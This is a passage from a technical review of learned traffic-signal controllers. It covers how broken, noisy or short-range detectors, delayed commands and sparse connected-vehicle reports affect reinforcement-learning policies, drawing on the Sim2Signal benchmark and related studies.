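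So a learned controller need not cause more hard braking, and in light traffic it can cause much less, because fewer drivers have to stop. However, the comparison favoured the learned controller. The fixed-time plan was the simulator's default, with a 90-second cycle, and traffic was only about 50 vehicles per lane per hour, so the plan must have stopped many drivers for an empty cross street. An actuated signal would have avoided many of those stops. Karbasi and colleagues note that they did not test other traffic volumes. The result for crossing vehicles is more worrying, because side impacts tend to injure people more seriously than rear-end crashes. Karbasi and colleagues suggest that a signal has little influence on vehicles already passing through the junction.

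There is less evidence from real streets, and it concerns conventional systems. *Effect of signal timing on vehicles’ near misses at intersections* cites a study of more than 170 junctions in Florida that found fewer crashes at those with adaptive signals than at isolated ones. That study used signal timing sheets and had no data on actual traffic. The conflict and collision figures given here for learned controllers all come from simulation, where drivers brake according to a formula.

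The remaining case is a late green for an ambulance, where the safety rules cause some of the delay. If an ambulance on the side street calls for a green just after phases 2 and 6 start, the controller first completes their 10-second minimum green and then 4.4 seconds of clearance. At 40 mph the ambulance covers about 850 feet in those 14.4 seconds, so the request has to arrive while it is at least that far away. If the policy makes the request late or not at all, none of the layers between the policy and the lamps will detect a fault.

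## Noisy, failed and short-range detectors

A broken detector can lead a policy to hold a full road at red for an hour, though it cannot cause conflicting greens. Some detector errors do far more harm than others, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### How detectors go wrong

Many junctions use inductive loops, coils of wire in the road surface that sense the metal of a vehicle above them. A loop can get stuck off and report an empty lane even when a vehicle is above it, or get stuck on and report a vehicle all the time. Even a working loop can make errors, such as counting two close cars as one. A camera covers more of the road, but low sun, heavy rain or a lorry in the next lane can hide vehicles from it, often in several lanes at once.

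Every detector has a limited range. Al Rafi and colleagues, drawing on American traffic-detector handbooks, put it at about 60 metres for cameras and anywhere from a few metres to 35 for loop installations. Only special designs for fast roads come close to 100 metres. Readings can also arrive late because the network or the image processing is slow.

| Error | Typical cause | Reading when eight cars wait |
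|---|---|---|
| Miscount | Any detector, at any time | Usually a few too many or too few |
| Stuck off | Broken loop or wire | 0, for days if nobody repairs it |
| Stuck on | Faulty loop | A vehicle, even after all eight have left |
| Hidden vehicles | Glare, rain, a tall vehicle | Too low for as long as the cause lasts |
| Short detection zone | A range of, say, 10 metres | 1 |
| Late data | Slow network or processing | The queue as it was some time ago |

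Measured failure rates are scarce, and the best figures come from freeways. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loops in which 25 percent sent no data and the rest were missing 29 percent of their measurements on average, so only about half of the expected data arrived. The loops sent their data to a distant archive, so some of the losses may have happened in transmission. A loop wired directly to a signal cabinet might do better, but perfect detection is still rare.

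### Why a dead detector is worse than a noisy one

Suppose eight cars wait on the main road and five on the side street, and a simple rule gives green to the longer queue. Each reading has a random error with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and a standard deviation of 3 cars. The true difference is 3 cars, and the error in the measured difference has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) = 4.24. The rule picks the wrong road when the measured difference falls below zero:

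P(wrong) = Φ(−3 / 4.24) = 24 percent

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 10, the error probability rises to 42 percent, so the rule does little better than choosing at random. Averaging four independent readings, each with a standard deviation of 3, halves the noise and cuts the error probability to 8 percent.

Averaging detector readings reduces noise only if their errors are independent. Four camera images taken in the same second share the same glare, so averaging them does not remove the error it causes. Readings taken over a longer period have more independent errors, but the queues change in the meantime.

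Random noise is also less likely to cause a mistake as the neglected queue grows, so that road soon gets a green light. If the rule wrongly favours the side street until 20 cars wait on the main road, the queues differ by 15 cars and the chance of another mistake is about 0.02 percent.

Averaging can't correct for a dead loop. If the main road's detector is stuck at zero, it reads zero whether 8 cars are waiting or 80, and the average of four readings is also zero. The rule then serves the side street whenever a car is there. If six cars a minute arrive on the main road, sixty more are waiting ten minutes later. Only a rule that ignores the readings, such as a minimum recall, will serve them.

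A loop detector that is stuck on wastes time because the controller keeps giving its road green after the traffic has gone. Actuated control limits this loss with a maximum green time, which a learned policy may lack.

A short detection range falls between noise and outright failure. With a 10-metre zone, queues of eight and five cars both register as one car, so the rule's input doesn't show which is longer. An empty road still registers as zero, so the signal does not waste green time on it. The rule therefore has roughly the same information as an actuated signal.

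### Training with failures

Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, simulated one four-legged junction, with traffic based on counts from a real one, and made its detectors fail during training. They also designed the policy's inputs with failures in mind. For each phase, the policy receives the longest queue in any lane the phase serves. If two lanes hold eight and six cars and the detector on the first lane fails, the input drops from eight to six, which still indicates a queue. The policy also receives the time since each phase last had green. This time comes from a clock, so detector faults can't affect it, and the policy can learn to serve a road that has gone a long time without green even when its detectors register no cars.

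They also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the neural network during training. The network then cannot depend on any one unit and has to learn several ways of reaching a decision from different inputs.

In Rodrigues and Azevedo's main scenario, a working detector had a 1 percent chance of failing at each step, and a failed one had a 5 percent chance of recovering. Failures therefore lasted 20 steps on average, and about one detector in six was out at any moment, reporting zero. They also tested failures that were equally common but lasted ten times as long, and a single detector that failed for two hours of the four-hour run. In each case, the failure affected either single lanes or the combined reading for a whole phase. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

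| Failures | What fails | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Single lanes | 315 | 222 |
| Short | Whole phases | 355 | 286 |
| Ten times longer | Single lanes | 259 | 233 |
| Ten times longer | Whole phases | 437 | 281 |
| One, for two hours | Single lane | 223 | 215 |
| One, for two hours | Whole phase | 241 | 234 |

With no failures, the learned controller averaged 202 seconds, compared with 300 for an actuated signal with perfect detectors and 341 for a fixed-time plan. With dropout, it beat the actuated signal in every case, although by only 14 to 19 seconds in the two hardest. Without dropout, it was slower than the actuated signal in three cases and slower than the fixed-time plan in two.

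The actuated signal ran on the simulator's default settings, so a tuned one might have narrowed the gap. More importantly, the test failures followed the same random pattern as the training failures. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to handle faults that occur during its training. A policy trained without failures performed erratically once they began.

### Junctions without detectors

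Many cities have junctions with no detectors at all. Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data*, estimated the traffic at such junctions from the neighbouring ones. The estimate for junction k is the average of the readings at its n neighbours one step earlier:

ŝ(k, t) = (1/n) · Σ s(j, t − 1)

If the four neighbouring junctions report 6, 10, 4 and 8 cars, the estimate is their average, 7. The average is used because cars arriving now must have passed a neighbouring junction shortly before. It cannot reveal a queue that starts locally, such as cars leaving a stadium car park.

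Mei and colleagues tried several ways of using the estimates, and training a single policy for all junctions worked best. In one version, they trained it only at junctions with detectors, then ran it at the others on estimated readings. In other versions, they also trained it at the junctions without detectors, using rewards estimated by a second neural network. On a simulated New York network of 48 junctions, 12 of them without detectors, the best shared policy averaged 317 seconds. Learned control at the 36 equipped junctions with fixed plans at the other 12 averaged 1,013 seconds, and fixed plans everywhere averaged 1,100.

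When each junction had its own policy, the policies at junctions without detectors learned only from estimated readings and rewards. The New York average rose to 1,332 seconds, worse than with fixed plans at every junction. The shared policy could also do worse than fixed plans. On an artificial grid of 16 junctions, the version trained only on real readings averaged 351 seconds with one junction unseen but 808 seconds with three, compared with 714 for fixed plans. Estimates also became less reliable when two unseen junctions were next to each other.

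A fixed-time plan is a fair baseline here, because a junction without detectors cannot run actuated control. But the method can fill in missing readings only if the software knows which junctions lack data. A failed loop detector sends a zero that looks like a real reading, and a list of faulty detectors would not show the gaps left by unconnected vehicles.

### Randomize the faults or repair the readings

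Domain randomization deals with unlabelled faults by varying them in training. For each training episode, Al Rafi and colleagues drew a new detection range between 1 and 100 metres, a noise level with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 5, and a 10 to 30 percent chance that each lane's detector was dead. The policy had to work reasonably well across all of these conditions. A policy trained this way may become too cautious and give green to empty roads, because it has learned to treat every zero reading as a possible fault.

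Reconstruction puts a second network, an autoencoder, between the detectors and the policy. In training, it receives corrupted readings and learns to output the correct ones. For example, if two through lanes usually fill at similar rates, but one lane's detector reads seven and the other's reads zero, the network can replace the zero with something nearer seven. The policy then acts on the repaired reading as if it were real. This can work only where the remaining detectors' readings help predict the missing one. Al Rafi and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on randomized faults, so the two approaches rely on the same assumptions about which faults occur.

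A third group of methods trains a similar network but gives the policy a compressed code instead of a repaired reading. The code is meant to stay the same whether or not the reading is corrupted. Al Rafi and colleagues adapted four of these methods, which were developed for images, to traffic counts.

### The Sim2Signal benchmark

Al Rafi and colleagues compared all these remedies in *Sim2Signal*, published in September 2026. Their benchmark covers every kind of mismatch, with 18 remedies, 33 settings and 10 road networks of 1 to 16 signals, modelled on places in the United States, Germany and China. They applied each remedy to two learned controllers. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate the Q-values described earlier, and PressLight learns from a reward based on max-pressure control.

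Al Rafi and colleagues trained policies in one traffic simulator, CityFlow, and ran them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. They first matched the two simulators, so that a policy's average travel time differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds when no fault was present. They then added one kind of fault at a time and recorded the gap, which is the average travel time in SUMO with the fault minus that in CityFlow without it. Gaps of up to about 20 seconds are therefore little evidence that a fault affected travel time.

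The benchmark's detector tests used noise with standard deviations of 3, 5, 10 and 20, detection ranges of 100, 50, 20 and 10 metres, and a 5, 20, 50 or 70 percent chance that each lane's detector reported zero for the whole hour. Four further settings combined all three faults. The table gives the median gap in seconds over the ten networks and four settings in each category, calculated from the benchmark's published results. "No remedy" means direct transfer, which is using the trained policy without adjustment.

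| Fault | Controller | No remedy | Domain randomization | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | DQN | 102 | 60 | 30 |
| Noise | PressLight | 57 | 44 | 33 |
| Short range | DQN | 322 | 103 | 54 |
| Short range | PressLight | 61 | 99 | 72 |
| Failed detectors | DQN | 69 | 265 | 138 |
| Failed detectors | PressLight | 90 | 118 | 77 |
| All three combined | DQN | 252 | 65 | 74 |
| All three combined | PressLight | 155 | 40 | 75 |

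The median gap, pooled over every detector setting and both controllers, was 126 seconds with no remedy, 81 with domain randomization and 58 with reconstruction, the lowest of any remedy. But results varied so much between settings and controllers that the pooled figure is a poor guide to any particular junction. Domain randomization did best when all three faults occurred together, which is the kind of mixture used in its training. When detector failure was the only fault, domain randomization nearly quadrupled the DQN's median gap and reconstruction doubled it.

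Al Rafi and colleagues report that, of the three detector faults, failures had the smallest median effect and short range the largest. This is true of the DQN, but PressLight was harmed most by failures. Short range may harm the DQN so much because it changes every reading at once. A policy that has always seen whole queues no longer gets a large reading at any junction.

The low figure for failed detectors is compatible with the argument that a dead detector is worse than a noisy one, because noise affects every lane, while a 5 percent failure rate leaves most junctions with at most one dead lane, and other lanes often serve the same phase. With no remedy, the DQN's median gap was 47 seconds at a 5 percent failure rate and 48 at 20 percent. It rose to 333 seconds at 50 percent and 606 at 70 percent, once whole roads had disappeared from the readings.

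### How far to trust the numbers

Each value in the benchmark comes from one run with one random seed, which matters most for the detector-failure results. At four of the five single junctions, the DQN's gap was identical at failure rates of 5 and 20 percent, presumably because detectors had failed in the same lanes. On a three-junction network in Cologne, the gap fell from 77 seconds to 14 when the failure rate rose from 5 to 20 percent. More broken detectors do not make a signal work better, so the result must depend on which lanes' detectors happened to fail.

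Some policies could also fail badly under faults that barely affected others. With the mildest noise, the DQN's gap at one junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, was 251 seconds and PressLight's was 7. On a three-junction network in the same city, the DQN's gap was 120 seconds and PressLight's was 2,080. The harm came largely from the particular trained policy, so a good result on one network is weak evidence of how the same method will perform on another.

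The gaps also varied with congestion. They were largest on the busy Bullhead City networks, where the remedies recovered the most. At a quiet junction in Ingolstadt, Germany, there was little to recover, and the remedies often made performance worse. With the mildest noise, the DQN lost 9 seconds there without a remedy and 78 seconds with domain randomization.

The scoring favoured the remedies, because Al Rafi and colleagues averaged each remedy's five best evaluations in SUMO but evaluated direct transfer only once. An agency cannot try a policy on the street dozens of times and count only the best results. Even with this advantage, no detector remedy helped on every network and in every setting.

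The tables also give average queues and delays, which are less reliable than the travel times. At the highest noise level, the average delay is about 8 seconds on every network and with every remedy. This is almost exactly the mean of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 after negative values are set to zero (20/√(2π) = 8.0), so the delay figure apparently comes from the corrupted readings. The failure results have the same problem. At a junction in Cologne with a 70 percent failure rate, the repaired DQN has an average queue of zero, yet only about half of the usual 2,000 vehicles got through and the average travel time was 457 seconds. An agency that judges a learned controller by the detectors that feed it could make the same mistake and see empty roads where the failures are worst.

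### When a fixed plan would do better

The benchmark includes a fixed-time plan that gives each phase 30 seconds in turn. This plan is crude and not tuned to the local traffic, but detector faults cannot affect it. The learned controller with no remedy was slower than this plan in 63 of the 120 DQN tests with a single type of detector fault. With reconstruction, it was still slower in 50 of them.

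Max-pressure control coped well with noise, as expected, since its mistakes shrink as queues grow. However, it calculates no pressure for a queue hidden by a failed detector, and on the three-junction network in Cologne it averaged 1,257 seconds with a 5 percent failure rate, against 169 for the fixed-time plan.

The usual claim that learned control beats fixed-time control applies only when detectors work about as well as they did in training. The benchmark does not include an actuated controller, which would have been a more useful comparison than fixed-time control. It also leaves out detector loops that are stuck on, readings that arrive late, and pedestrians, whose crossings would take up green time that no policy may shorten.

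### Delayed commands

Delayed commands, rather than detectors, caused the largest gaps in the benchmark. Many signals show drivers a countdown, and a new phase can start only when the countdown ends. Al Rafi and colleagues had the policy choose every 10 seconds and delayed each choice by 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds, so two to six commands were always waiting to take effect.

Suppose commands take effect after 20 seconds, eight cars are waiting on the main road and five on the side street, and the controller has already requested two 10-second greens for the main road. If five cars leave during each green, the main road will be empty when the next command takes effect. A policy that uses only the current queues will still request the main road again because its queue is longer, wasting a green on an empty road.

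The successful remedies predict what the traffic will be when the command takes effect. Delayed-Q starts from the current reading, uses a learned traffic model to simulate the waiting commands in order, and chooses the best action for the resulting state. PRLight predicts the later state in a single step and also uses readings from neighbouring junctions. The table gives the DQN's gap in seconds at one junction in Tempe, Arizona.

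| Remedy | 20-second delay | 60-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 373 | 607 |
| More training without a delay | 328 | 338 |
| Training with the delay, no prediction | 366 | 368 |
| Delayed-Q | 24 | 109 |
| PRLight | 32 | 102 |

Training under the delay achieved almost nothing by itself, so the improvement must come from the prediction. Both prediction methods assumed a 20-second delay but still removed most of the gap when the true delay was 60 seconds. Unlike the detector remedies, they helped consistently across the networks. The delay was the largest problem in the benchmark and also one of the easiest to fix.

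These delays are long for a signal without a countdown. The commercial controller that Zhang and colleagues tested took about 5.2 seconds to change phase, though a minimum green can add to that. The result probably matters more for late readings. If a count is 20 seconds old, the policy is again choosing for traffic that has moved on, and the same kind of prediction should help. If the detector timestamps each reading, the controller can calculate how old it is.

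### Restricted phase changes, weather and other goals

Real controllers also block some phase changes. Al Rafi and colleagues enforced the ring-and-barrier rules in SUMO, but not in training, on the four networks for which they had American signal plans. Some settings blocked about 43 percent of the phase changes the policy had learned to use, and the strictest setting fixed the phase order completely. The software discarded each blocked request and kept the current green.

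The resulting gaps were among the smallest in the benchmark. Randomizing the rules during training reduced them, as did adjusting the training simulator to behave more like SUMO. Adding a shield reduced them further in every case. Without a shield, each refused request wastes the time until the next decision. Combining randomized rules with a shield worked best, so the fixed safety rules need not reduce service much if developers build them into the policy.

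Changes in driving were harder to handle. To simulate snow, the benchmark cut the cars' acceleration from 2.6 to 0.5 metres per second squared and their braking from 4.5 to 1.5. At the Tempe junction, the DQN's gap was then 1,036 seconds without a remedy and between 71 and 104 seconds with the remedies. Snow was the harshest case, and in milder conditions several remedies made no difference or did harm. The benchmark kept the amount of traffic the same, so these results do not cover changes in demand.

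For the final mismatch, Al Rafi and colleagues changed the goal, scoring the policies on a mixture of queues, emissions, near misses and fairness between roads that the policies had not trained on. Only one remedy did better than no remedy. It ran trial policies, inferred the weights of the hidden goal from their scores, and retrained with those weights. It also kept the original policy as an option, so it could never end up worse.

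Their first fairness measure scored a gridlocked policy higher than a fair one. It compared the number of vehicles served on each road where somebody was waiting, and a junction in total gridlock serves every road equally because no vehicles get through. They fixed this flaw, which is easy to repeat, by adding waiting time to the score.

### Finding a faulty detector in service

All the detector remedies in the benchmark are designed to keep the controller working well despite a broken detector, but none identifies which detector is broken. Conventional equipment takes the more direct approach of logging detectors that look faulty. It is hard to decide how long a detector must go without registering a vehicle before that counts as a fault.

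If vehicles arrive independently, the chance that a working detector counts nobody while m vehicles were due is

P(silence) = e^−m

In a lane that normally carries six vehicles in five minutes, a working detector has a 0.25 percent chance of registering none in that time. At a junction with ten such lanes, checking for this every five minutes would produce a false alarm every three to four hours. If the software waits until twelve vehicles were expected, which takes ten minutes, the probability falls to 0.0006 percent and false alarms come months apart. At night, with six vehicles an hour, the same test takes two hours, which is acceptable because a failed detector delays few people then.

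Real traffic arrives in groups from the previous signal, so working detectors are silent more often than this formula predicts. A closed road also silences them. Comparing detectors helps tell faults from empty roads. A silent detector is suspicious if the next lane is busy or if the junction upstream has just released twenty cars towards it.

A loop that is stuck on can be identified during a long green, because cars leaving a queue have gaps between them and a working loop at the stop line switches off briefly after each one. A loop that stays on through a whole green is either faulty or has a broken-down car on it, and in both cases its reading is useless for estimating demand.

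Once the software has flagged a detector, it can pass the policy an estimate instead of the false zero and place a minimum recall on the affected phase. If enough detectors fail, it is better to stop using the policy. In the benchmark, the DQN with no remedy was slower than the crude fixed-time plan on one of the ten networks at a failure rate of 5 percent, on three at 20 percent, on six at 50 percent and on nine at 70 percent. A well-tuned local plan would outperform the DQN at a lower failure rate. These figures suggest that the controller should switch to the fixed plan well before half of its detectors have failed. An agency could find its own threshold by simulating its junction with failed detectors in more and more lanes.

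## Control when only some vehicles report their position

A loop in the road detects every vehicle that passes over it, but only at that spot. A connected vehicle reports its position and speed along the whole approach, but the vehicles around it may report nothing. A controller that relies on these reports therefore works from a sample of the traffic. Repairs can't fill the gaps in that sample, so the controller's performance depends heavily on how much can be inferred from a small sample.

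### How a position reaches the signal

The reports can travel by short-range radio or through the mobile network. *Using Reinforcement Learning with Partial Vehicle Detection for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a radio design in which each equipped car broadcasts a standard "basic safety message". A roadside unit at the junction extracts the useful fields and passes them to the computer that runs the policy. In *Estimation of jam density and saturation flow at signalized intersections*, Seo, Kusakabe and Oguchi (2026) used data from a Japanese system of this kind, in which cars send the time and their satellite position, state and attributes about every 100 milliseconds. A car doing 40 mph moves about six feet between two messages.

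The mobile-network route is longer. *Privacy-Preserving Adaptive Traffic Signal Control in a Connected Vehicle Environment* (Tan and Yang, 2023) describes a version in which cars report to a data centre, the data centre sends combined figures to a control centre, and the control centre sends timings to the lights. The lights keep running the old plan until a new one arrives. Losing one car's reports hardly matters in this arrangement, but an outage at the data centre stops the reports from every car at once.

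Reported positions are also less exact than the message format suggests. *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection* (Ducrocq and Farhi, 2021) cites research in which satellite positioning could identify a car's approach but not its lane. In the invented junction, phases 1 and 6 serve the same approach, one for left turns and the other for through traffic, so a controller that doesn't know the car's lane cannot tell which green it needs. *Leveraging Trajectory Continuity to Enhance Real-Time Traffic Signal Control* addresses this problem by using the continuity of each car's path.

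The FCC (2024), which regulates US radio spectrum, requires vehicle communications in the 5.9 GHz band to move from dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) to C-V2X, a cellular-based system. Under a later notice (FCC, 2025), all DSRC roadside units must stop operating by 14 December 2026.

A policy designed around DSRC, like the one Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues trained, needs only positions and speeds, so it can also run on data from C-V2X radios. However, a car that has only a DSRC radio cannot reach a C-V2X roadside unit, so the share of cars reporting to a junction could fall as soon as an agency switches its equipment. Reports sent through the mobile network are unaffected.

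### How many vehicles are connected

Seo and colleagues give one of the few recent measurements of the share of connected vehicles on real streets. They collected position reports at three Tokyo junctions from December 2024 to May 2025. On the five approaches with traffic counts, between 1.2 and 4.1 percent of vehicles were connected. These percentages are approximate because detectors counted the total traffic in a different period. In most signal cycles, no more than one connected vehicle stopped.

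American data from car makers can cover a somewhat larger share of vehicles. A study in Birmingham, Michigan, which used data from General Motors vehicles, estimated a penetration rate of 6 percent for one movement in March 2022. Such a rate includes only cars whose data the agency can get, so a car that reports to its manufacturer isn't counted if the manufacturer doesn't share the data.

Seo and colleagues point out that most research assumes at least 10 percent of vehicles report their position. Results at 20 or 40 percent describe traffic that most agencies don't have yet.

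### What a small sample shows

Suppose n cars are waiting and each is connected with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the controller receives no report at all is

P(none) = (1 − p)^n

The obvious estimate of the queue is the number of connected cars divided by p. It is right on average, but its standard deviation is

√( n(1 − p) / p )

When 10 percent of vehicles are connected and ten cars are waiting, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them reports its position. If the queue is estimated by dividing the number of reporting cars by 0.1, the estimate can only be 0 or a multiple of 10, and its standard deviation is 9.5 cars.

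| Connected share | Chance of no report from a queue of 10 | Standard deviation of the estimate | Average place in the queue of the last connected car, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 22.1 cars | 5.7 |
| 10% | 35% | 9.5 cars | 6.4 |
| 30% | 3% | 4.8 cars | 8.0 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 3.2 cars | 9.0 |

As the last column shows, merely counting connected cars discards information, because a car that stops well short of the line has other cars in front of it. The University of Michigan's *Improving traffic signal timing with a handful of connected vehicles* (2024) gives the example of a car stopped about 100 feet back, which strongly indicates at least three or four vehicles ahead. Seo and colleagues' reference value for Tokyo, one stopped car every 7.88 metres, gives just under four cars in 100 feet. The position of the last connected car therefore sets a minimum queue length. When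 10 percent of cars are connected and at least one car in a ten-car queue reports, this minimum averages about six cars.

Longer queues are more likely to be detected when only some vehicles report their position, whereas a failed loop detector can hide even a long queue. If 10 percent of vehicles report, the chance that none of 40 waiting cars does is 1.5 percent.

### The quiet side street

Control is much harder in low traffic. A side street with 60 cars an hour, 10 percent of them connected, averages one connected car every ten minutes. If the controller changes phase only in response to a connected car, an unconnected driver who arrives first waits ten minutes on average, and about one in seven such drivers waits more than twenty. The connected car is typically tenth in the queue when it arrives. If only 2 percent of cars are connected, the average wait is 50 minutes.

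Training cannot teach a controller to distinguish an empty side street from one with a single unconnected car, because the position reports are the same in both cases. The cheapest remedy is a loop detector at the stop line, which only has to detect that a vehicle is present. Without a loop, the agency can guarantee the side street a green at regular intervals, such as every two minutes.

Guaranteeing the side street a green every two minutes takes little time from the main road here. Each one needs a 10-second minimum green and two 4.4-second clearance intervals, so the main road loses about 19 seconds in every 120, or 16 percent of the time. If a car arrives every minute on average, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one is waiting after two minutes, so few of these greens go to an empty street.

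### Training a policy on partial reports

Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to control one junction. For each approach, the network receives the number of connected cars and the distance to the nearest one. It also receives the time of day, the time since the phase started and whether the light is yellow. At each time step, it keeps the current phase or switches to the next. A fixed check enforces a minimum and a maximum phase length, whatever the network chooses.

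The reward uses the speed that cars lose:

r = − (v_max − v) / v_max

where v is a car's speed and v_max the speed limit, averaged over all cars. A stopped car costs one point per second and a car at half the limit costs half a point. The important detail is that the reward counts every car, connected or not. A simulator can do this because it knows where all the cars are. The policy thus learns what a few reports usually imply about the cars that send none.

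The researchers tested the policy with 72 cars an hour on two approaches, 180 on the third and 360 on the fourth. With 20 percent of cars connected, it achieved about 80 percent of the gain it achieved with full detection. A later paper misreported this as an 80 percent fall in waiting time. The main comparison was with a fixed plan with 24-second greens, the easiest baseline to beat. The policy also beat an earlier rule-based controller by the same group, which responded to each connected car's arrival, at every rate.

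In heavy traffic, the share of connected vehicles made little difference. From 5 am to 9 pm in a simulated day, the controller did nearly as well with 20 percent of vehicles connected as with 100 percent, but around midnight it did visibly worse with 20 percent. Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues compare dense traffic to a liquid, in which a few cars represent the flow, and sparse traffic to separate particles, in which each car matters.

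Ducrocq and Farhi represented the junction to their network as a grid, with each lane divided into 8-metre cells up to 160 metres from the stop line. One layer of the grid marks the cells that contain connected cars, a second gives those cars' speeds and a third marks the lanes with a green light. They applied domain randomization to the penetration rate, choosing a random share of connected cars between 0 and 100 percent for each training episode. They then compared delay under the policy at each share with delay when every car reported.

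| Connected share | Extra delay compared with full detection |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 50 to 80% |
| 10 to 40% | about 20 to 40% |
| Above 40% | below 20% and falling |

When fewer than 20 percent of vehicles were connected, the policy held some greens so long that every approach jammed and the junction locked. Ducrocq and Farhi attribute this to the small number of visible cars and to the policy having learned to avoid phase changes. The design of the inputs probably contributed. The input image does not include the time elapsed in the current phase, so it stays the same while no connected car appears. If a policy always makes the same choice for the same input, then once it keeps the green, it will keep it for as long as no connected car appears. Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues avoided this by including the elapsed time and setting a maximum phase length. Ducrocq and Farhi also suggest a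 maximum green, but concede that it would turn their controller into roughly a fixed-time plan when very few vehicles are connected.

They say the controller becomes worth installing at 20 percent, but their experiment doesn't establish that. They compared it with max-pressure control and another rule-based method only under full detection. Even then, it barely outperformed those methods at a simple two-phase junction, so a further loss of 20 to 40 percent would probably make it worse than a max-pressure controller with working loop detectors.

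### Using full information in training only

*CVLight* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea of training on hidden information. It trains a critic network, which estimates how good each situation is, and an actor network, which chooses the phase. During training, the critic receives data on all cars, while the actor receives data only on connected ones. The critic is no longer needed after training, and the actor runs on data from connected cars alone.

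The actor receives the current phase, how long it has lasted, the number of connected cars in the incoming and outgoing lanes, and the average delay of those cars in each lane. Delay builds up over time, so one connected car that has waited 50 seconds carries information about the last 50 seconds. The reward is the negative of the junction's pressure, calculated from all cars.

With 10 percent of vehicles connected, the better-informed critic made little difference on a simulated network of four junctions. Average delay was 4.53 seconds with it and 4.58 seconds without it, a difference within the noise of 96 test runs. The critic helped more when the minimum green was only 5 seconds, cutting delay from 10.8 to 8.27 seconds. These delays are averages over the cars on the approach at each moment, so they are much lower than a driver's total delay and are useful only for comparing controllers.

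The fixed limits on green time affected delay at least as much. With the same informed critic and 10 percent of vehicles connected, raising the maximum green from 40 to 120 seconds increased delay from 4.53 to 5.18 seconds. At 30 percent it made almost no difference. Raising the minimum green from 5 to 7 seconds at 10 percent nearly halved the delay, because the controller stopped switching phases on little evidence. The simulated clearance interval was 3 seconds, including a 1-second yellow that is too short for a 40 mph road, so needless switches would add more delay at a real junction.

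### When the connected share changes after training

Penetration rates rise gradually as people replace their cars, and they can jump when an agency contracts with another data supplier. Mo and colleagues trained controllers at a 10 percent penetration rate and ran them at higher rates, which should have made the task easier. The table gives average delay in seconds. PressLight and the DQN are the two types of learned controller from the *Sim2Signal* tests, here trained with rewards that count all cars.

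| Controller, trained at 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVLight, informed critic | 4.53 | 4.34 | 4.24 | 4.14 | 4.09 |
| CVLight, ordinary critic | 4.58 | 4.43 | 4.33 | 4.30 | 4.25 |
| PressLight | 4.94 | 5.38 | 5.53 | 6.15 | 9.13 |
| DQN | 5.39 | 5.62 | 5.87 | 6.98 | 33.37 |

More data made PressLight and the DQN worse. If ten times as many cars are connected, a queue produces ten times as many reports, so a network that has learned to treat three reports as a long queue receives thirty for the same queue. The average delay of the connected cars does not grow with their number, which probably explains much of CVLight's stability. *Cooperative Vehicular Traffic Monitoring in Realistic Low Penetration Scenarios* reached a similar conclusion about traffic measurements in general. Average speed barely depends on the connected share, but vehicle counts are usable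 only if that share can be predicted.

CVLight also performed somewhat worse at a connection rate it was not trained on. When 30 percent of vehicles were connected, the version trained at 10 percent had a delay of 4.24 seconds, compared with 3.82 for one trained at 30 percent. This 11 percent increase is modest for a controller that was not retrained.

Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues also found that a policy can work well over a wide range of rates around the one used in training. Their policy trained at 20 percent stayed close to the best possible result between 10 and 40 percent, and the one trained at 80 percent did so between 50 and 100. When the rate is uncertain, they advise training at a low estimate. On this evidence, training at 100 percent is the worst choice. Mo and colleagues describe an earlier controller trained this way that performed poorly below 40 percent.

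Max-pressure control is not trained, so it is not tied to the share of connected vehicles used in training. If one car in five reports on every street, all the measured queues and pressures shrink by the same factor on average, so the same phase still has the highest pressure, though the measurements remain noisy. *OCC-MP* (Ahmed, Liu and Gayah, 2024) tested three forms of max-pressure control on a simulated grid of 64 junctions with 20 to 100 percent of vehicles connected. All three performed worst at 20 percent and improved most between 20 and 40 percent.

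### Estimating the queue first

The methods so far choose a phase directly from vehicle reports. The alternative is to estimate the queue and its uncertainty, then let a conventional optimizer or a policy act on the estimate.

Suppose a light has been red for 60 seconds on an approach where cars arrive at random, averaging six a minute, and 10 percent of cars are connected. Unconnected cars arrive at an average of 5.4 a minute, however many connected cars come. If no car has reported, the estimated queue should therefore be 5.4 cars, with a standard deviation of 2.3. If one has reported, the estimate should be 6.4. Dividing the number of reporting cars by the connected share instead gives 0 and 10.

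The connected car's position narrows the estimate further. If the car arrived after 40 seconds and stopped in fifth place, the queue is those five cars plus the unconnected cars that arrived in the remaining 20 seconds, which average 1.8. The estimate is therefore 6.8 cars with a standard deviation of 1.3, so one report has almost halved the uncertainty.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic State Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification at Signalized Intersections*, do this systematically. Their model updates the queue one short step at a time:

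X(t) = X(t − 1) + A(t) − B(t)

A(t) is 1 if a car arrives, B(t) is 1 if a car leaves, and both are 0 otherwise. A car leaves whenever the light is green and somebody is waiting. In the model, each arriving car reports itself with a probability equal to the connected share, and the stopping place it reports includes random error. The program can keep the full belief state described earlier because the state is only one queue.

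The result is only as accurate as the program's estimates of the arrival rate and connected share, which come from past data. Wang, Wang and colleagues assume that both stay constant over the period they pool, and that connected cars are a random sample of all cars. Pooling a longer period brings in more cars but makes the first assumption less accurate. Keeping track of the uncertainty in the estimates, rather than using a single best guess, lets an engineer see whether there is enough data.

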